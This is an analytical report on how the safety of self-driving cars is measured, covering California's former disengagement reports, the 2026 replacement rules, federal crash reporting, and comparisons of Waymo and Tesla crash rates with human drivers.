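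A company's past forecasts matter more when the public has only its word that a system is ready. Tesla knew far more than outsiders about its own software in 2016, and Musk still misjudged the date of the coast-to-coast drive by about eight years. A new assurance from Tesla therefore deserves little weight without supporting data. But if the company published complete figures for its driverless miles, crashes and remote interventions, its missed dates would be no reason to ignore those figures.

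## What did disengagement reports measure?

California used to require developers to report some of the figures that Tesla now does not publish. From September 2014 until April 2026, companies testing self-driving vehicles on the state's public roads had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how far the vehicles had driven in autonomous mode and how often a failure or safety concern had ended autonomous driving. In 2020, these figures were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020), though developers were already questioning their value.

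### What companies had to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe driving required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, it meant switching off autonomous mode to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode.

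The reporting rule covered only testing on public roads in California. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies could leave out testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, testing of systems below Level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

These exclusions removed most of the driving by the two best-known programmes. Tesla held a testing permit but did no autonomous testing on California's public roads in 2017, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Its customers were using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, across the state at the time. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million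 miles between 2023 and September 2025. Waymo apparently drove these miles in its commercial service, and disengagement reports did not include commercial miles.

### The last report

The final set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles. That is about twice the 4.5 million given a year earlier in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives three companies' entries.

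| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These figures probably cover only tests with a safety driver. The three mileages add up to 4.7 million. The hearing paper attributes 4.192 million of the 9 million miles to driverless testing, which leaves about 4.8 million with a safety driver.

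The table ranks Zoox far ahead of Waymo, and chance doesn't explain the gap. With only 20 events, Zoox's long-run average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles, but even the low end is twice Waymo's figure. However, the two companies were probably testing different things. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, so the reports no longer covered its most dependable driving.

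In a hypothetical example, a company drives a million easy miles with one disengagement per 100,000 miles, and 100,000 difficult miles with one per 5,000. It reports 30 disengagements in 1.1 million miles, or about one per 37,000. The state then lets it run the easy routes as a commercial service, so its next report covers only the difficult miles. The reported rate is now one disengagement per 5,000 miles, about seven times worse, although the software is the same.

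Something similar may have happened to Waymo. Its average fell from 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report, to 19,234 in the last report. In between, it went from testing in California to running a large driverless service there. The drop is much more likely to mean that its safety drivers were doing harder work in 2025 than that its software had become worse.

The DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway, and concluded that Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a planned Uber taxi service, was not ready. The group's headline claim is that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement was an average. If disengagements came at random, about one 700-mile stretch in three would have had none. The drop from 2,044 miles in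 2024 still needs explaining. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its tests to harder roads or a new vehicle.

### How the rate can improve while safety gets worse

Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* explains that companies typically told safety drivers to take over if they had any doubt, but what counted as doubt varied by driver and company. A cautious company therefore reported more disengagements than a bold one with the same software. Testing on easy roads led to fewer disengagements, because drivers usually have fewer reasons to intervene on a mile of motorway than on a mile of city street with pedestrians. According to The Robot Report, Waymo wrote that it deliberately looked for challenging places, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems it could fix.

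Companies also decided for themselves what to report, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. Google replayed disengagements in a simulator to find out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. This is a sensible way to separate necessary takeovers from needless ones, but if a company reports only the takeovers that its simulations show were necessary, the accuracy of its report depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

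California's DMV described its disengagement rule inconsistently. The regulation limited disengagements to failures and cases where safety required a takeover. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state abolished the reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that reported every routine takeover would look much worse than one that reported only the necessary ones, even if their cars drove identically.

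A simple model shows what happens when drivers begin to trust a system. Leaving aside the disengagements that the system starts itself,

disengagements per mile = (dangerous mistakes per mile × share the driver catches) + unnecessary takeovers per mile

Suppose the system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Cautious drivers catch 99% of these mistakes and also take over unnecessarily four times in 10,000 miles. The company reports about five disengagements per 10,000 miles, or one every 2,000.

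After some months the drivers trust the car. They no longer take over unnecessarily, but they catch only 80% of its mistakes. The company now reports one disengagement every 12,500 miles, a sixfold improvement. The software hasn't changed, but testing has become 20 times as dangerous, because uncaught mistakes have risen from one every million miles to one every 50,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues make this argument in general terms in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). As the software improves, drivers are likely to become less aware of their surroundings and slower to accept that they need to take over. Some dangerous moments go unnoticed by both the driver and the system, and never appear in the data because luck prevented a crash. Zhao and colleagues conclude that treating the disengagement rate as a safety indicator is wrong and potentially dangerous,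 partly because it gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of safety. In the model, a manager could get the sixfold improvement at once by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### The Pony.ai crash

A count of disengagements also gives every event the same weight, whatever happened next. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting itself down. The Assembly's hearing paper, quoting a Californian study of the case, traces the shutdown to a tiny rounding difference in the car's calculations. The difference was harmless, but a diagnostic check could wrongly flag it as an error in the car's location.

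At 30 mph, a car travels about 34 metres in 2.5 seconds. A person with no warning would have had to notice the shutdown, work out where the car was heading and steer it back within that distance. A Level 4 system is supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition when something fails, but this one shut down without doing so.

A disengagement report would count the shutdown as one event, the same as a takeover by a driver who was wary of a double-parked lorry. It would barely change the annual average. A false alarm in the car's own safety check led to this crash, yet false alarms can look like harmless noise in such data.

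California withdrew Pony.ai's permit, then restored it in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was aboard. Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately after the crash, and its recall covered only three vehicles. The fault was easy to fix once found, but no trend in the company's earlier disengagements would have predicted it.

### What the reports could show about one company

The figures are more useful for tracking one developer over time, because its roads, drivers and definitions usually change less from year to year than they differ between companies. Zoox averaged one disengagement every 160 miles in 2017 and one every 60,682 miles in the last report. Easier routes or a stricter definition of disengagement could explain part of this nearly 400-fold increase in distance, but hardly all of it. The data are good evidence that Zoox's system improved greatly, though they don't show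 that it was ready to drive without a human.

Shorter trends are harder to interpret. Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving company, averaged 28,520 miles per reportable disengagement over the whole of 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half. Its software may have improved that quickly, but a change in its routes or in what it considered reportable could have produced the same increase.

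The descriptions of individual events can be more informative than the rate. From the 2020 reports onwards, the DMV published who had initiated each disengagement. This matters because a car with no driver has to detect its own failures. If the share that the system initiates rises while the total falls, the system may be getting better at detecting problems. A rising share alone is weak evidence of this, because the share also rises when drivers stop paying attention.

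Disengagements are also useful for planning tests. Zhao and colleagues had earlier used 51 months of Waymo's data to fit statistical models of software improvement, and found that the models could help forecast future disengagements. But they warn against using such a forecast to decide whether a car is safe enough. Developers keep updating the software, so the version a company wants to release has always been driven the least. An update can also make the software worse even when the long-term trend is good. If a new version fails ten times as often as the last one, the forecast stays the same until the extra failures begin to happen.

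### What replaced them in April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Developers had told the department that disengagements often happened for routine reasons and were less closely linked to safety than the other measures under discussion. The DMV agreed and dropped the reporting requirement. The companies had an interest in ending the reports, but their criticism was largely correct.

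California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which new reports each type of permit requires.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover | Yes | No | Level 3 systems only |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicles stuck in traffic (immobilisations) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
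| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports, for commercial services, were due by 30 September. Companies must also pass on any notice a police officer issues when one of their vehicles appears to break a traffic law.

The count covers braking in autonomous mode on public roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A braking event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph) of speed while doing so. This is hard braking, at about half the acceleration of gravity. A car braking at just over 5 metres per second squared has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to lose enough speed.

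The DMV chose this threshold after companies objected that an earlier draft would count harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public. It added the speed limit because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. It also dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event and what the company had done about it. Companies still have to report the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it.

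### Do the new measures avoid the old problems?

Reporting hard braking is the biggest improvement, because the car's instruments can record it whether or not a safety driver is paying attention. Unexpected braking is also a hazard. The hearing paper cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022.

However, a low number of braking events can be a bad sign. A car should brake sharply for a child running into the road, but one that never detects the child records no braking. A company could also lower its count by making the software brake more gently, which would prevent some rear-end collisions but cause some frontal ones. The 35 mph limit excludes most residential streets, where pedestrians are common. The measure also excludes Waymo's passenger trips, because commercial services don't report braking.

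The new reports on system failures solve one of the problems with definitions. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report a failure whatever their simulations predict would have happened, so they can no longer use a simulator to decide which failures count. Overcautious drivers shouldn't raise the number of reported failures either, because a takeover counts only if it was a response to a failure.

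But the rule defines a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A broken sensor clearly qualifies. If every component works but the software misjudges which way a cyclist will turn, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition also mentions "degraded" performance, so the DMV could interpret it more broadly. Otherwise, the new reports may leave out errors of judgement, which are some of the most important mistakes a self-driving car can make.

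The figures are also hard to trust because a failure enters the report only if the test driver takes over in response to it. A driver who doesn't notice a failure makes the company's figures look better.

The data only partly show differences between roads. Companies must give the location of each failure and braking event to four decimal places of latitude and longitude (within about 11 metres), but they report miles only as totals for each vehicle and type of permit. Readers could therefore see that a company had ten failures on motorways, but not whether it drove 10,000 or a million miles on them.

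### Counting interventions in Teslas

Systems below Level 3 are still exempt, so neither the old reports nor the new ones cover cars driven by Tesla's customers or its Californian ride service, which has a driver at the wheel. But the new rules give the DMV more room to challenge how a company classifies its own vehicles. The department may rely on a manufacturer's demonstrations and on reports from other regulators and the media when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

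There are no official figures for how often Tesla's FSD needs help, so estimates come from owners who record their own drives or from outside testers. An intervention in a customer's car is much like a disengagement in a test car, and the count has the same weaknesses. Nervous owners take over sooner than trusting ones, who may miss the mistake entirely, and some owners take over only because the car has chosen a slow lane. Separating safety-critical interventions from the rest helps, but each owner then has to judge what would have happened if they hadn't taken over.

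Voluntary logs also have a problem that California's reports did not, because owners don't have to record all their miles. If they record every intervention but leave out half of their uneventful miles, a system that needs help once in 1,000 miles appears to need it about once in 500. If enthusiasts mostly share their best drives, the system appears to need help less often than it does.

Comparing David Moss's drive of more than 11,000 miles without taking over from FSD with Nuro's average of 646 miles between interventions could be misleading. Moss's run was an exceptional one on carefully chosen routes, while Nuro's figure comes from all its reportable testing in California. If Moss were a randomly chosen driver on ordinary trips, his run would imply with 95% confidence that FSD averaged at least 3,700 miles between interventions.

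Software updates quickly make pooled logs out of date. FSD version 15 appeared in November 2026, so an average that includes months of driving on earlier versions mostly describes software that Tesla has replaced. Each new version needs fresh data, and if drivers intervene only once every several thousand miles, a few hundred volunteers may take weeks to record enough interventions for a reliable average.

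An outside tester can remove some of these problems by using the same drivers, the same routes and a written rule for when to take over. The tester can then compare two versions of FSD, or FSD with a rival's system, on those roads. However, the sample will be much smaller and will probably contain none of the rarest mistakes.

Tesla already collects driving data from its customers' cars, so it could produce a far better count of interventions than either owners or testers. Figures for each software version and type of road, with a published rule for deciding which interventions were necessary, would show whether the system is improving. They still wouldn't reveal mistakes that drivers didn't notice, unless those mistakes ended in a crash.

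## What do crash records show, and how can they be compared?

Crash data avoid one weakness of disengagement counts, because a crash usually leaves a record even if nobody in the car was paying attention. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report crashes on American roads that involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA publishes the reports, and most comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers start from them.

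### What the federal order requires

According to Waymo, a company running an automated driving system must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage. The database therefore includes crashes in which a taxi backed into something at 1 mph. For Level 2 systems, the order covers only more serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or an airbag inflates. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that Tesla came under the broader requirement in Austin because it moved the human supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat.

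The SGO does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so the reports don't show whether a company with 20 crashes drove a hundred thousand miles or ten million. Electrek (2026) made this point when Tesla reported five robotaxi crashes one month and one the next. An ice storm had stopped the Austin service for several days in January, so less driving may explain part of the drop.

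Each report gives only the worst injury in the crash, so nobody can use the reports to count the people hurt. For a few months in 2025 the form also had no field for the zip code, which researchers need to compare a fleet with human drivers in the same neighbourhoods.

Companies may withhold the written description of a crash by claiming it contains confidential business information. Tesla did this in every robotaxi report until May 2026, whereas Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*. Without Waymo's account of a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, readers would know only that a robotaxi had injured a child. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* relates that account, in which the child ran out from behind an SUV and the car braked from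 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said that a human driver would have hit the child at about twice the speed, but that estimate comes from the company's own model.

Redaction is still a problem in crash records for customers' cars. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) identified three redacted filings involving deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from them.

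### How to make the comparison fair

A crash rate means little until you compare it with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions. A group led by John Scanlon of Waymo has published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist of good practices for such comparisons, and it is becoming an international standard. Most of the checklist covers ways the two sets of data can fail to match.

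The crashes being compared have to be equally severe. Data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, which leave out most small bumps, while a robotaxi company must report them. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. The simplest solution is to compare only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, because both kinds of data record these fairly well.

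Crash rates should also be compared on similar roads. In the second quarter of 2025, Tesla recorded one crash per 6.69 million miles with its Autopilot system in use and one per 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, according to Fortune (2026). But people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the difference in roads may account for much of the gap.

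Crashes per mile and crashed vehicles per mile are easy to confuse. American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company divides the number of its own vehicles that crashed by the miles they drove, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. A fleet with 2.6 crashed vehicles per million miles would look 37% worse than human drivers if compared with the 1.9, but it is 21% better on the correct comparison.

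Dividing crashes by total miles driven understates how often each driver crashes, because one crash can involve two cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. This counts as one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would therefore look twice as bad as these drivers, even though it crashes just as often.

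NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the number of recorded injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. The correction makes robotaxis look safer by comparison, so it is worth checking how much a result depends on it.

Finally, the benchmark has to reflect where the fleet drives within a city. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with

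0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1

If the fleet has two crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 25% higher than the city's average but 35% lower than human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo adjusts for the mix of streets using data for small areas of each city.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo has applied all these steps to its 271.3 million driverless miles. It counts every crash, regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its car.

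| Crash outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals based on those counts. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the benchmark.

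The results have barely changed as the mileage has grown. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for its first 220 million miles, to the end of March. But the totals combine every version of the software since driverless service began, so the effect of a bad update would be slow to show up in them.

Waymo corrects for unreported crashes only in the middle row. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. People probably also fail to report some airbag and serious-injury crashes, which would mean that the other two benchmarks are slightly too low and Waymo's reductions are larger than shown.

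Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest in crashes that usually result from a driver's mistake. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. It also had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

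Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end collisions, though it still had about half as many that injured someone as would be expected of human drivers (88 against 169). These collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause many of them by hitting a Waymo from behind, but a taxi that brakes unexpectedly could contribute to such a crash without being legally at fault.

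The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the city. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. However, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study that found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix. Different crash definitions or benchmarks could produce this disagreement even if the driving was much the same.

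### Who has checked the results?

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed. Scanlon and colleagues published the human benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million driverless miles that year and to 56.7 million in 2025. Waymo cites these papers to answer the question of whether anyone outside the company has validated its methods, but its own researchers led all three studies.

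Waymo's crash data are unusually open. Anyone can download the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmark for each small area, and match the crashes with NHTSA's files. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has praised this and called on other companies to do the same. Outsiders can recalculate the rates and find mistakes in Waymo's arithmetic, but they still rely on Waymo's reports of what happened. Waymo would risk being caught if it hid an injury crash, since the other people involved would know about it and NHTSA can investigate.

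Waymo's classification of crashes leaves more room for doubt. The company counts a serious injury only after a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived in time. It has counted only three serious-injury crashes, so late reports confirming three more could double the rate, though it would still be 90% below the benchmark.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was properly parked or in which nothing touched it. Police data leave out such vehicles too, so the exclusion applies equally to both sets of data. But if a Waymo's odd manoeuvre makes two other cars collide and nothing touches the Waymo, that crash isn't counted.

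Insurance claims provide a separate check, because people file them to get compensation and they do not depend on the SGO or the police. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Claims also give some indication of fault, since people mostly claim against the party they hold responsible.

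The first Swiss Re study's team was less independent than its data, since three of its six authors had also co-written Waymo's 2024 crash paper. Still, a bias in police reporting could not easily produce the same result in insurance claims.

### Objections to Waymo's comparison

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, one of the best-known sceptics, wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The evidence on crashes that injure people is now much stronger than that suggests. But Zipper is right that an *equivalent* trip is a demanding standard, and Waymo's benchmark does not fully meet it.

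The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which drivers it is compared with, and the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulations, it does compare its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. A benchmark of careful drivers probably wouldn't reverse the result. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers.

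Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an inflated airbag have fallen about as much as crashes with an injury. This is good evidence against the claim that empty seats explain the low injury rate.

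The empty miles still matter to a passenger choosing between a taxi and driving. If a Waymo drives a mile empty for every mile with a passenger, each passenger mile carries the crash risk of two miles of driving. That would double its injury rate to about 1.35 per million passenger miles, 64% below the benchmark. Adding the assumption about careful drivers shrinks the reduction to 28%. Both assumptions are pessimistic, and human taxi drivers also cover many miles between fares. Even so, the benefit for a careful driver who switches to Waymo could be much smaller than 82%.

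Vehicle age seems to matter less. Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, and many new cars brake automatically in an emergency, so the second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these cars, and both reductions were only two percentage points smaller than those against all cars. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average.

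Waymo cannot yet adjust its human benchmark for the time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than private motorists do, as a taxi service might, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Weather matters less because Waymo and the human drivers share the same streets, though a taxi company can pause its service in a storm while some people keep driving.

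The comparison also excludes freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The comparison is still fair for city streets, but it provides no evidence that the freeway service Waymo suspended in November was safe.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla also publishes crash rates for FSD (Supervised). *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reported about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one in North America. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. Tesla did not publish injury rates.

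Tesla estimates the American average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles, from federal road statistics, by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car was towed away. It correctly counts vehicles instead of crashes. But Tesla classes a collision as major mostly when an airbag or another restraint deploys, and a car can be towed without its airbags deploying. If the American figure includes many such crashes, human drivers look worse than they would under Tesla's own definition.

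Tesla estimates other parts of the American average using data from its own manually driven cars. The federal data do not split crashes between highways and other roads in the way Tesla does, so the company assumes that the split is the same as for those cars. To estimate minor collisions, it assumes that American vehicles as a whole have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as manually driven Teslas. But good automatic braking may turn some major collisions into minor ones, in which case the ratio for cars that have it would not fit older cars. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could push the average up or down.

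Tesla rightly considers its own manually driven cars a better comparison. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its application for approval in Europe, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on main urban roads, 50% fewer on smaller connecting roads and 40% fewer on local streets.

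According to Motorhead, Tesla advertises a much larger reduction, claiming that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The two figures may cover different periods and versions, but the comparison group alone makes a large difference. On main urban roads, the reduction rises from 69% to 90% when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have no active safety features.

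Even the comparison within Tesla's fleet has a serious weakness, which Tesla acknowledges to European regulators. The comparison does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Suppose that FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in dry weather and three in rain. If 5% of FSD miles and 25% of manual miles are in rain, FSD will have 1.1 crashes per million miles and manual driving 1.5, so FSD will look 27% safer only because drivers use it less in the rain.

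Like any Level 2 record, the figures also measure the software and the driver supervising it together. Tesla itself argues that FSD's safety comes from the whole arrangement, including the system that checks whether the driver is watching. The results can therefore help someone decide whether to use FSD as instructed, but they don't measure the safety of a driverless Tesla.

Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of tests on European roads. That count covers only collisions attributed to the system, while Waymo's comparison includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, so the two kinds of figure can't be compared directly.

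In more recent federal data, Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, up 171% on a year earlier, and argues that these crashes have risen faster than mileage. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. Those miles are more dangerous, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software drove as well on each type of road as before. Separate crash rates for highways and other roads would show how much of the increase came from this change in where the system was used.

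### The critics' error about Tesla's first taxis

By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in its Austin taxi service, almost all with a safety monitor aboard. Electrek estimated from a chart in Tesla's earnings report that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that Tesla's taxis crashed nearly nine times as often.

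This comparison makes several of the mistakes that the RAVE checklist warns against. Tesla had to report every damaging contact, including those in which its taxis reversed into objects at 1 and 2 mph. Police would rarely hear of a human driver doing the same. The benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles also counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. It equals two crashes per million miles, close to the national figure of 1.9, but the fair figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

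A rough correction removes most of the ninefold gap. About 72% of police-reported crashes cause only property damage. Allowing for the 60% of those that police never hear of, and the 32% of injury crashes, the human rate becomes

3.3 × (0.72 ÷ 0.40 + 0.28 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 7.3 crashed vehicles per million miles

Human drivers would then have had about six crashes in 800,000 miles, so Tesla's total of 14 is about 2.4 times as many. This probably still overstates the difference, because the benchmark includes quiet rural roads and freeways, and because people may not mention a 1 mph bump even to the researchers who estimate unreported crashes.

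The critics' method would also make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers. ArenaEV cites 1,267 Waymo reports over 125 million miles, or one every 98,600 miles, which the method would treat as five times the human crash rate. Yet Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

EVXL also used a milder benchmark, Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for its customers. By that measure, the taxis crash about four times as often. But Tesla counts a minor collision in a customer's car only when the impact almost triggers the airbags or seat-belt tensioners, so its figure would leave out a car reversing into a pole at 1 mph.

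Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison. Two of the 14 crashes injured someone, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla first reported one of them as property damage only, and added the injury and a hospital visit five months later. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.6 in 800,000 miles. Tesla's total is close to that, but two crashes are far too few to show whether its robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

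The critics still had reason to worry. Safety monitors should prevent some crashes, so a fleet with monitors ought to do better than human drivers, and these figures don't show that Tesla's did. Tesla's taxis also had about 1.7 times as many reported contacts per mile as Waymo's, which had no monitors. This comparison is better than the one with police data because both companies report under the same order, although their streets and stages of development differed. Because Tesla's crash descriptions were redacted, outsiders could not tell which of the 14 crashes were its fault.

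### Tesla's driverless safety report

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless taxis on 22 October 2026. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-generated news summary, says the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Using police data, it estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four with an airbag deployment over the same distance.

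Tesla's estimates of human crash rates look reasonable. They work out at 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles, somewhat below Waymo's benchmarks of 3.77 and 1.61, so Tesla has not overstated how often human drivers crash. Oddly, the summary includes California among the places covered, although Tesla's cars there still have a driver at the wheel.

The claim of no injuries is harder to accept. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that Tesla reported this to NHTSA as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left it out of the safety report because the car hit no other road user, or because the injury was only alleged. Waymo counts any injury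 alleged in an SGO report. Under that rule Tesla would have one injury crash against nine expected, which is still a good result for so short a distance.

Tesla had made a vaguer claim in July, when it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. Ashok Elluswamy said that any reported incidents were caused by other road users hitting stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The federal reports for the month to mid-July fit this description. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, found two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla that had no passengers. The May crash in Houston, in which a remote operator drove a taxi into a tree stump, does not fit unless Tesla blames the operator rather than the system.

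Motorhead warns that driverless crashes surged afterwards, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. Tesla's announcements imply roughly 600,000 driverless miles in August and a million in September, compared with 380,000 in all the months before. The rate therefore fell from about 24 reported crashes per million miles before August to 15 in August and six in September. The crash counts are small, the mileages are approximate, and Tesla may still amend its reports, but there is no sign in these figures that the taxis were getting worse.

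How safe a company's cars appear can depend as much on which crashes it includes as on how the cars drive. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* counts eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin. Four happened during driverless taxi work, none at more than about 5 mph. The two that injured people happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard, so they belong in an account of the Cybercab's development but not in a report limited to driverless taxis.

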